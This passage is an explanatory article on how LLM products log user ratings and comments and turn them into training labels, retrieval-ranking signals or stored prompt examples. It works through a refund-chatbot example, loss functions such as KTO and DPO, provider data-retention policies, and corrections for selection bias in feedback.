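# User Feedback in Language Model Products as Training Labels, Retrieval Signals and Prompt Examples

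## What user feedback in a product is and where it can be sent

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to reply to what people type. Companies build chatbots, search tools and customer-service assistants on these models, and commonly ask users to judge the answers, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each one. User feedback includes those clicks, star ratings, emoji reactions and written comments. It also includes behaviour that hints at an opinion, such as copying an answer or asking the same question again. Developers use feedback to measure a product's quality and, in several different ways, to change what the product does next.

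Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on its website. A customer asks whether they can still get a refund on headphones they bought three weeks ago. The assistant searches the shop's documents, finds a returns policy and replies that refunds end after 14 days. The customer clicks thumbs-down and writes "wrong policy".

Those two words don't explain why the customer clicked. The search may have returned last year's policy or another country's. It may have returned the right policy, which the model then misread. Or the answer may have been correct, and the customer thinks 14 days is a bad rule. A developer who wants to act on the click has to guess which of these happened from whatever else the product logged with it.

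### What the product logs

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a kit for building assistants of this kind, and AWS's *Accessing and analyzing user collected feedback* sets out the format. The chat page sends identifiers for the conversation and the message, the addresses of the source documents, the rating, a reason picked from a fixed list, and the comment. A program on the server uses the identifiers to look up the question and the answer, adds the name of the model, and stores the result as one record. For the refund complaint, a full record would look roughly like this:

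- Conversation: an identifier that leads to all the earlier messages
- Question: "Can I still return these?", plus the reworded version that went to the search engine, "Can a customer return headphones after three weeks?"
- Answer: "Refunds end 14 days after purchase."
- Retrieved documents: returns-policy.pdf and delivery-terms.pdf
- Model: name and version
- Rating: negative, with the reason "Inaccurate"
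- Comment: "wrong policy"
- Time of the click

The identifiers matter because a thumbs-down is useless if nobody can match it to an answer. MLflow, a logging tool for AI applications, keeps a trace of each answer, which is a log of the steps the application took to produce it. Microsoft's *Collect user feedback* describes a set-up in which the application sends the trace's identifier to the user's screen with the answer, and the user's click sends the same identifier back. If the answer appears word by word, the identifier arrives only at the end, so the feedback buttons can't be used until then.

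Nobody has yet checked whether the policy was wrong. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, accepts comments of any length, stores at most 1,024 characters of each and doesn't check their meaning, according to its *Access Models API with Apex*.

### Clicks, behaviour and paid judges

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement of an answer, like the thumbs-down and the comment. In its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft lists the usual forms as yes-or-no ratings, scales such as five stars, and short questionnaires or open text. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers how satisfied the user is. If the customer had ignored the buttons and rephrased the question, or closed the chat and phoned the shop, the developer would have had only implicit feedback.

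Developers turn to behaviour largely because so few users leave ratings. In *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), 5.55% of the 70,450 support conversations carried a rating. Behaviour takes more interpretation than a rating does. In *UXBench* (2026), Hong, Zeng and colleagues used logs from a large Chinese assistant and flagged an answer as skimmed when the user's next message came within 30 seconds and very quickly for the answer's length. They then had a language model check the flagged cases. They also point out that a user who shares an answer may be pleased with it or about to complain.

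Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read answers. A model that predicts people's preferences was 55% accurate without these signals and 64% accurate with them, but the participants were paid and had their webcams on.

Papers draw the line between explicit and implicit feedback in different places. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message "implicit". It is explicit by the definition above, because the user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the heart.

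Much of the human judgement used in training comes from full-time annotators employed by the major companies, rather than from either of these sources. Annotators typically read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A customer usually sees a single answer and judges it without guidelines, though ChatGPT occasionally shows two and asks for a choice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that the quality of their judgements is hard to control. A company can catch careless annotators by mixing questions with known answers into their work, but it can't do that in the middle of a customer's chat. The headphone buyer knows what the receipt says, which an annotator wouldn't, but also has a refund at stake, which could bias the buyer's judgement.

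In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) compared users' ratings of conversations with annotators' ratings. They took 100 conversations that users of an Alexa cooking and home-repair assistant had rated from 1 to 5, and asked three annotators to rate the transcripts from the user's point of view. When the scores were reduced to good or bad, the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time and with the users 61% of the time.

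The paper attributes this to stricter annotators, whose average rating was 2.7, compared with 3.4 for users. That comparison overstates the difference because the sample contained 20 conversations at each rating level, so the users' average within it must be 3.0. The agreement is still weak, but this doesn't show who was right, since the annotators had only read about cooking that the users had done themselves.

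### Three uses for one thumbs-down

The shop's developers can use the record to change the model itself, what the search engine returns, or what the model reads before it answers.

Changing the model means changing its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. In fine-tuning, the thumbs-down becomes a training label that marks the answer as bad. A training label is the value that a training procedure treats as correct for an example. Since most answers never get a rating, developers often first train a reward model to predict the score a person would give. The reward model can then grade any number of answers that no person has judged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgements, then further train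 the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Han and colleagues did this with users' clicks. They trained a reward model on a million replies, each labelled by whether a user had given it a heart. They then used its predictions, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a version of Meta's Llama model. One round took one to two days on 256 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. In the refund case, the label would mark "14 days" as a bad answer without supplying a better one. A model trained on many such clicks may simply become less likely to state refund limits, including the real ones.

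The developers could change the search instead of the model. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching stored text relevant to a question and placing it in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The shop's assistant already does this. A thumbs-down can lower the rank of returns-policy.pdf, so that another document comes up when the next customer asks about refunds. This addresses the cause of the complaint if the file was out of date, but if the model misread a correct file, it hides the right policy from everyone who asks later. The search had also returned two documents, and the developers can't tell from a rating of the answer which one, if either, was at fault.

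The last option is to keep the case and show it to the model when a similar question arrives. An in-context example is a past question and answer placed in the prompt for the model to imitate, with no change to its weights. The application picks these examples from a feedback store, a searchable collection of rated answers, corrections or lessons. An answer with a thumbs-down is a bad example, so a person or another model first has to turn it into something usable, such as a corrected answer or a short lesson like "check the country and the date of purchase before quoting a refund period". The store can also hold a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, so that later prompts include both the answer and how to reach it.

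Some evidence suggests that user comments contain information a model can use. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the answers with and without the complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

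Those numbers come from a third model, which checked whether each revision addressed the complaint. This favours the revision written with the complaint in view. On the real conversations, human checkers agreed with that model only weakly (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experiment also repaired the same answer that had drawn the complaint, whereas a stored lesson has to help other users. Before the test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove complaints that would not hold for everyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% remained. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, which is a fair correction but would be a bad rule for everyone else.

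| | Training label | Retrieval signal | Stored example or lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow: waits for enough ratings, a training run and a release | As soon as the ranking updates | The next similar question |
| Cost | Large computing bill, plus testing of the new model | Little computing; needs a rule for which document to blame | Someone must write or check the correction; every prompt that includes it gets longer |
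| Undoing a mistake | Retrain, or go back to an earlier version of the model | Restore the old ranking | Delete the entry |
| Who a wrong rating reaches | Potentially every user of the model, on any topic | Anyone whose question would have brought up that document | Anyone who asks something similar |

Product designers know that training is slow. *Feedback + Control*, a design guide from Google's PAIR research group, warns that improvements to a model can almost never happen immediately, because engineers may have to wait for more data or the next version. The delay also gives engineers time to notice a bad batch of ratings.

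Training on feedback can change a model's answers for all users, but each rating usually has little influence. One mistaken thumbs-down among a million training examples hardly matters, so the main danger is errors that many users share, such as disliking a true answer. In a feedback store, a single mistaken entry about refunds can appear in the prompt for the very next customer who asks about them. A developer can reduce that risk by applying a lesson only to the person who gave it, though then nobody else benefits from the correction. This restriction also makes it less likely that one customer's details will appear in another's answer.

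Deleting an entry is easy once someone has noticed the bad answers and traced them to that entry, which requires a log linking each ranking change or stored lesson to the click that caused it. After a model has been trained on feedback, deleting the original record does not change its weights.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with a rating

The shop's record stays in the shop's storage unless the shop passes it on. But when a person rates an answer in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the rating goes to the company that trains the model.

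OpenAI users can opt out of having their chats used for training, but if they then click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation may still be used, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. *Data controls in ChatGPT* repeats this rule and adds that personal accounts share data for training by default.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and the May version of its *US privacy policy* (2026) give no separate retention period for rated conversations. Under the general rule, OpenAI keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. It can keep a chat longer for security or to meet legal duties, or if it has already removed identifying details and detached the chat from the account.

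According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in one of its consumer products, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other chats. The stored feedback leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied that content into the chat.

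Google can collect more than the conversation a user gives feedback on. Gemini's Keep Activity setting saves chats and allows Google to train on them. When a user with the setting off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it. Trained reviewers read this material. Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the account, and uses it to develop products and machine-learning technologies.

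Providers restrict their use of business customers' data more by default, but rating an answer can lift some of those restrictions. OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts or from its API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models, unless the customer opts in. In the Playground, the API's testing page, users who click thumbs-down can choose to share the conversation up to that point, including files, if their organisation has enabled the button. Anthropic does not train on data from its commercial products by default, but makes an exception for feedback, according to a separate page also titled *Is my data used for model training?* The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for all members. Google exempts Workspace users of Gemini Notebook, its tool for working with one's own documents, from human review even after they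 rate an answer, according to its page *What happens when you send feedback*.

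## How a rating becomes a training label, and what that assumes

To train a model on a thumbs-down, a developer needs a loss, a formula that scores the model's behaviour on an example, with lower scores for better behaviour. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Choosing a loss means deciding what a click is evidence of and how to treat the answers nobody rated, which are the great majority.

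In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and $y$ is the answer. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to that answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural.

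### Copying the liked answers

The simplest conversion keeps the answers with a thumbs-up, discards everything else and fine-tunes the model to reproduce what is left. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on examples of good answers. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives the standard loss, which here becomes an average over the liked answers:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \text{average of } -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

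The loss falls as the model gives the liked answers more probability. Unrated and disliked answers don't affect it, so the shop's thumbs-down on "Refunds end 14 days after purchase" would have no effect on training.

There is a theoretical case for SFT on liked answers. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that SFT on good answers raises a lower bound on the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises. Here, that quantity is the chance that a new answer from the model earns a thumbs-up. The logged answers came from the old model, so the developer can estimate this chance by weighting each liked answer by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and averaging over the whole log with all other answers counted as zero. Because $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for any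 positive $u$, replacing the ratio with $1 + \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gives a lower bound on this estimate. Training can change this bound only through the log-probability of the liked answers.

The two quantities are equal when the new model matches the old one. The gap between them widens as the models diverge, so the guarantee weakens as training goes on. The guarantee also applies to the chance of a thumbs-up, which is not the same as the chance of a good answer.

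Adding disliked answers to the training loss with a minus sign can ruin the model. As an answer's probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making disliked answers less likely. Removing these answers makes training stable, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), but may leave few good answers to copy for hard problems. In a product, this would leave the fewest examples for the questions that draw the most complaints.

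### Predicting the click

A developer can instead train a classifier to predict whether an answer will get a click. Let $c$ be 1 if the user clicked thumbs-up and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the classifier's predicted probability of a click. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\left[\,c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

If the classifier predicts a 1% chance of a click, the loss is 4.6 when the user clicks and 0.01 when they don't. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the predictions match how often people click. The classifier can then serve as a reward model.

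Unrated answers enter this loss as zeros, as they did when Han and colleagues trained their reward model on heart reactions. Silence therefore counts as mild disapproval, and the classifier learns the chance that an answer pleases the user multiplied by the chance that a pleased user clicks. Suppose a chatty answer pleases 50% of users and 2% of those pleased users click, while a plain answer to the same question pleases 90% and 0.5% of those click. The chatty answer gets a click 1% of the time and the plain one 0.45%, so an accurate classifier will score the chatty answer higher.

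A developer with both thumbs-up and thumbs-down data could train a classifier on rated answers only. The classifier would then predict which button a person would press, given that they press one.

Rare clicks make a classifier hard to train. If users click on 0.1% of answers, a classifier that always predicts "no click" is right 99.9% of the time, and most training batches contain few or no clicks. Developers therefore upsample clicked answers, including them in the training set more often than they occur in use. Han and colleagues upsampled clicked messages from about 0.1% of all messages to 10% of the training set.

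Upsampling changes what the scores mean. The real odds of a click are 1 to 999, but in the training set they are 111 times higher, at 1 to 9. To convert a score back, the developer divides its odds by 111. A score of 0.50 has odds of 1 to 1, so the real odds are 1 to 111 and the real chance is about 0.9%. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a real chance of about 7.5%. Dividing all the odds by the same number doesn't change the ranking of answers.

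Conversion can change how models rank by average score, however. Suppose one model's answers all score 0.50, while half of another model's answers score 0.90 and half score 0.05. The first model has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.475. But the converted scores give average click rates of 0.9% for the first model and 3.8% for the second. Anyone who uses such a classifier to compare models should convert the scores before averaging them.

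### A good or bad mark for each answer

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the language model directly on both liked and disliked answers, and limits how much any one answer can change the model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (*KTO*, 2024) based the method on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and give losses more weight than gains.

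The calculation starts from the log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It then compares $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, the average log-ratio over the answers the model would now give. (This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The value of the example is

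$$v = \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) \text{ if liked}, \qquad v = \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) \text{ if disliked}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda - v$, using whichever of the two weights applies. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default. The setting $\beta$, usually 0.1, controls how quickly the value levels off.

If a liked answer has a log-ratio of 2, the model is now about 7.4 times as likely to give it as before. With a reference point of 0.5 and $\beta$ of 0.1, the value is $\sigma(0.1 \times 1.5) = \sigma(0.15)$, or about 0.537, and the loss is 0.463. If the user had disliked the same answer, the value would be 0.463 and the loss 0.537, and training would lower the answer's probability.

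The model can't make progress by raising the probability of every answer that resembles a liked one, because the reference point $z_0$ would rise too. It has to raise the liked answer's probability relative to the others. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow because it requires generating new answers throughout training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replacing a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

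The curve $\sigma$ flattens at both ends. If a liked answer had a log-ratio of −40, the slope there would be about a fifteenth of the slope in the worked example, so the answer would barely affect training. Clicks are noisy, and this helps when the user pressed the wrong button. But if the answer is correct and hard to learn, KTO will tend not to learn it.

Unrated answers are not used. When likes and dislikes are unequal in number, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting them so that the likes' total weight is 1 to 1.5 times that of the dislikes. This is the reverse of loss aversion in prospect theory, but it usually worked better in their experiments. They add that dislikes may need more weight in some tasks, such as preventing toxic language.

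In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it did so even with 90% of the good examples removed. Most of this data began as comparisons between two answers, each split into one good and one bad example. Another test imitated a product, where each prompt has a single answer, by training a Mistral model on one answer per prompt. The KTO-trained model's answers beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO, with a margin of error of nearly four points on each figure. GPT-4 judged the answers in these tests. None of the training data consisted of clicks from a live product, so the tests show that a good or bad mark on a single answer can be enough to learn from, but they don't show whether this holds for marks from users.

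### Pairing liked and disliked answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to do the work of RLHF without a separate reward model. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta(r_w - r_l))$$

where $r_w$ is the log-ratio of the preferred answer and $r_l$ that of the rejected one.

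The rejected answer serves as the baseline, as the average does in KTO. If the preferred answer has a log-ratio of 2 and the rejected one 0.5, the expression inside $\sigma$ is again 0.15, and the loss is $-\log 0.537$, or about 0.62. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It leaves out unrated answers and rated answers without a partner.

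A product rarely collects two ratings for one prompt. A developer might therefore look for similar prompts, one with a liked answer and one with a disliked answer, and treat the two as a pair. This breaks a step in the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues start from the model that RLHF would ideally produce and work out the reward that each answer must have had:

$$\text{reward}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

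$Z(x)$ is a normalising term that depends on the prompt and takes a great deal of computation. DPO avoids computing it because the loss uses the difference between two rewards, and the two $Z$ terms cancel, but only when both rewards are for the same prompt.

A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose a good answer has a reward of 1, a bad one has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The old model is right 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 10% of the time on a hard one. On the easy prompt, the ideal model raises the good answer's probability only from 90% to 96%, a log-ratio of 0.07, because there is little room to improve. On the hard prompt, it lowers the bad answer's probability from 90% to 77%, a log-ratio of −0.16. If the developer pairs the good answer to the easy prompt with the bad answer to the hard one, DPO's formula gives a reward difference of about 0.22, when the true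 difference is 1, so training would push the model past the ideal. Pairing the good answer to the hard prompt with the bad answer to the easy one gives 1.78, so the formula can either understate or overstate the difference.

The ratings may also differ because the questions do. A shopper who asks about headphones and is told "yes, you can return them" may click thumbs-up, while one who asks about earbuds and is correctly told "no" clicks thumbs-down. Training on these two answers as a pair teaches the model to prefer "yes". It is safer to pair the disliked answer with a new answer to the same prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this by having models revise answers based on users' complaints. However, the user has never seen the new answer or said they prefer it.

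Users also disagree about identical answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can then favour the minority's preferred answer if the old model already favoured it strongly enough. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a 60–40 split, the old model would have to be about 58 times as likely to give the minority's answer as the majority's. With a 51–49 split, about 1.5 times is enough. KTO with equal weights shifts probability towards the majority's answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for good-or-bad marks, and DPO for comparisons that contain little noise or contradiction.

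### Training on the comment itself

All four conversions reduce the customer's "wrong policy" to the same label as any other complaint. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to this on three grounds in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. A correct but repetitive answer and a concise one full of typos can end up with the same score. Comments such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" have no obvious score. And when a model trains on several kinds of task, praise is easier to get on simple ones, which biases the learning.

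Their alternative places the comment $c$ in front of the prompt and trains the model to produce the answer that drew it:

$$L = \text{average of } -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

A model trained on answers paired with comments learns which kind of answer goes with which kind of comment, so bad answers are useful too. Answers without a comment are left out of the training data. When the model is in use, the developer puts a favourable comment in front of the prompt, such as "correct, and quotes the right policy", and the model writes an answer to match.

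In theory, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the old model's probability of giving it, times the chance that the answer draws the comment. Suppose the old model answers "14 days" 80% of the time and "30 days" 20% of the time, and users write a particular comment of praise after 1% of the first answers and 6% of the second. The products are 0.8% and 1.2%, so the trained model, asked for an answer that earns this comment, would answer "30 days" 60% of the time. The 1% and 6% rates depend on users' willingness to write as well as on the quality of the answer. If people praise friendly answers more readily than correct ones, a model asked for answers that earn praise will favor friendly ones.

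In pilot experiments, Luo and colleagues' method matched or beat fine-tuning on selected good answers and reinforcement learning, both of which rely on numerical scores. Their full method has a second stage in which the model generates answers conditioned on favourable comments, receives new feedback and trains again.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with training the model to predict the feedback text.

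### When unhappy users click more often

Every conversion so far takes its examples from the users who chose to give feedback. Suppose an assistant gives 8,000 good answers and 2,000 bad ones. Users click thumbs-up on 1% of the good answers and thumbs-down on 5% of the bad ones. The developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the answers are good.

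Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this if the developer knows the click rates. The propensity is the chance that an answer receives a rating, and each rating gets a weight of 1 divided by its propensity. Each thumbs-up then stands for 100 answers and each thumbs-down for 20, so the developer counts 80 × 100 = 8,000 good answers and 100 × 20 = 2,000 bad ones. As a formula, the estimated share of good answers is

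$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{rated answers}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of all answers, $y_i$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and $p_i$ is the propensity. An answer with a 1% chance of a rating appears in the sum 1% of the time and counts 100-fold when it does, so on average it counts once. This works only if every kind of answer has some chance of a rating. It also takes the clicks as honest, so a thumbs-up on a false answer would count as 100 good answers.

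The same weights can go into a training loss. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) did this for systems that predict people's ratings of songs and other items. On ratings from Yahoo's music service, weighting cut the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99.

The difficulty is finding the propensities. The developer knows that there were 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down among 10,000 answers, and has to work out the share of good answers and both click rates. That is two equations in three unknowns, as Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) put it in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. All of these situations produce the same ratings:

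| Share of answers that are good | Good answers with a thumbs-up | Bad answers with a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% |

A developer who takes the ratings at face value assumes that happy and unhappy users click equally often, as in the second row. Collecting ten times as many ratings would multiply all the counts by ten and leave every row as plausible as before.

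Morandi and Viswanathan, of Cisco, tested several corrections by simulation. They took 10,232 answers on 18 topics, treated GPT-4's scores as the truth and generated clicks at rates up to ten times higher for bad answers. The true share of good answers was 62.5%, but the raw ratings gave 26.2%. Weighting by each topic's overall response rate raised the estimate only to 37.9%, because dissatisfied users still clicked more within every topic.

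The closest estimate was 54.8%, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 72%. It relied on the assumptions that typically 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to. These assumptions suited the simulation, in which the basic response rate also averaged 7%. When the simulated users' click rates did not depend on quality, the same method was off by 12.5 points, while the raw ratings were off by 2.5.

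For a real product, they suggest supposing that about half of all answers are good and setting the assumptions from the totals on a dashboard. In the 10,000-answer example, this gives a thumbs-up rate of 1.6%, when the true rate is 1%, and makes unhappy users 1.25 times as likely to click, when they are actually 5 times as likely. Weighting by the suggested rates then returns an estimate of 50% good answers, which is the share the developer supposed. Their model allows for error around these figures, but the true ratio of 5 would still be more than two standard deviations away. They do advise checking the result against a small set of answers that people have judged, which adds information that the clicks don't contain.

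The result is unstable even when the propensities are estimated well. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) identifies high variance and dependence on accurate propensities as continuing problems with the method. With a 1% click rate, each thumbs-up counts as 100 good answers, so ten extra thumbs-up by chance add 1,000 good answers to the estimate.

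### Asking for ratings at random

A developer can estimate the true share of good answers by choosing answers at random and asking users to rate them. If everyone replied, 1,000 requests would give about 800 good ratings and 200 bad ones. The developer can then use that share to calculate the click rates. For example, 80 thumbs-up out of an estimated 8,000 good answers is 1%. The random sample can be small compared with the log. To correct the Yahoo ratings, Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of a set in which 5,400 people had each rated ten randomly chosen songs.

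Those ratings came from a study Yahoo ran with its internet radio listeners in 2006, described in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012). The listeners had also rated songs in normal use, and four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. This is partly because listeners steered their stations towards music they liked, but 65% also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

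A developer who asks a random sample of users for ratings still can't control which of them answer. Suppose that 30% of satisfied users reply and 60% of dissatisfied ones. Then 1,000 requests produce 240 good ratings and 120 bad ones, or 67% positive. That is closer to the true 80% than the 44% from voluntary clicks, but still too low. Since the 640 people who didn't reply could all have been satisfied or all dissatisfied, the developer can conclude only that the true share is between 24% and 88% without further assumptions. Even the Yahoo study had this problem, because people joined it by clicking a link in the radio player, and the main analysis kept only those who had already rated at least ten of the songs.

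Raising the response rate narrows that range. A developer can also pay judges to rate all of the randomly chosen answers. This removes non-response but replaces the user's opinion with a judge's, and in the Alexa study the two often differed.

### Only the answer shown gets a rating

Even when a user is honest and rates everything, each rating covers only the answer the assistant gave. A thumbs-down on "14 days" doesn't show how the user would have rated "30 days", because the assistant never offered it. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays. Ordinary supervised training doesn't have this problem because every example comes with the correct answer.

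*Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning* (Campos, Cho and colleagues, 2020) is an early paper on training question-answering systems from user feedback. The systems picked an answer from a passage of text, and users said only whether it was right. A system trained naively on such feedback tends to reinforce the choices it already makes. If two answers are equally good but the system shows one nine times as often, that one will be marked right nine times as often.

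Feedback-weighted learning divides by the chance that the system would show the answer, so that rarely shown answers count for more. The weight of an answer $y$ is

$$w(y) \propto \frac{e^{\pm\beta}}{\hat{q}(y \mid x)}$$

with a plus sign if the answer was right and a minus sign if it was wrong. Here $\hat{q}$ is the chance that the system shows the answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the feedback. Training then raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its weight. The system also has to try answers it doesn't favour, or it would never learn about them. Campos and colleagues had it follow its own preferences 97% of the time and choose completely at random 3% of the time.

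This is inverse-propensity weighting again, but here the developer can log the propensity because the system chooses which answers to show. The weighting corrects for which answers users saw, but not for which users clicked. Campos and colleagues left out unrated answers because they assumed a busy system would receive plenty of feedback anyway.

The method raised accuracy (an F1 score out of 100) from 49.0 to 53.1 on questions about Wikipedia articles, compared with 55.1 for further training with the correct answers. On cooking questions, which the original system had not been trained on, accuracy rose from 39.8 to 49.7, compared with 50.6 for training with the correct answers. The researchers simulated all the feedback from the known answers, so every rating was accurate, and they drew 50 rated attempts for each question. They set $\beta$ to 76, which made right answers outweigh wrong ones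 so heavily that wrong answers had almost no influence whenever there was a right one to compare them with. In practice, this is close to copying the liked answers, with extra weight on the unusual ones.

A chatbot has far more possible answers than a passage has phrases, so picking one at random would produce nonsense. Developers can instead let the model vary its wording and record how likely each answer was, but they learn nothing about good answers the model almost never gives.

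### Which turn earned the click

In a conversation, it can also be unclear what a rating refers to. Suppose the headphone buyer asks about refunds and the assistant gives the wrong policy. The buyer objects, and the assistant apologizes and gives the right one. The buyer then asks how to print a shipping label and clicks thumbs-up under the answer. The buyer could be rating the printing instructions, the correction or the whole conversation.

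The developer has to choose which part of the conversation to label. Han and colleagues' reward model reads up to ten turns of history, but each label applies to a single reply. In the buyer's case, that would credit the printing instructions but not the correction. Labelling the whole conversation as good would make the wrong policy more likely along with the right one, because the log-probability of a conversation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, and a single reward multiplies them all equally.

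The same problem occurs within a long answer, where one false sentence can lead a user to give a thumbs-down even though the other nine are true. With many conversations, a developer could estimate which kinds of reply tend to come before a thumbs-up. In a single conversation, the click is one rating for the combined effect of several replies, and it can't show how much each contributed. A written comment can if the user says which reply it is about.

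## Evidence from logged conversations

Companies store their products' conversations, so researchers can turn the feedback in old logs into labels and train a new model without collecting more feedback. If the new model is better, it is still hard to tell whether the feedback caused the improvement, because the logs also contain thousands of real questions and a working system's answers, and a model can learn from those without the ratings. The useful comparison is therefore with a second model trained similarly but without the feedback.

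### Stars against search words

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, using logs from eBay, which translates product titles automatically. Shoppers who hovered over a Spanish title saw the English original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. The log held 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had a five-star rating.

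The shoppers' stars had almost no relation to translation quality as judged by three bilingual annotators, who rated 1,000 of the titles again. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.05. The annotators barely agreed with one another either (a kappa of 0.12), so strings of product keywords may be hard to judge. One title for a packet of bean seeds averaged 1 star from shoppers and 4.66 from annotators. Shoppers may have been rating the beans, the photo or the seller. Kreutzer and colleagues averaged repeated ratings of the same title but had no way to identify hostile users.

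A translation model that had not been trained on product titles scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Training it with star ratings as rewards gave a score of 28.2, as did training with the ratings shuffled at random. Training only on five-star translations raised the score to 34.4, but training on an equally large random sample of logged translations raised it to 34.2. Nearly all of the gain came from training on eBay titles paired with the existing system's translations.

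Search logs were more useful. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it, found products and showed their titles in Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues collected the titles that shoppers clicked. They removed cases where the query was identical in both languages, or where the product's title contained almost none of the translated query. This left 164,065 examples, 15% of the collection. They then rewarded the model for using the shopper's words, so that someone who searched for "candado" (lock) would see that word in the title and not "cerradura", another word for lock.

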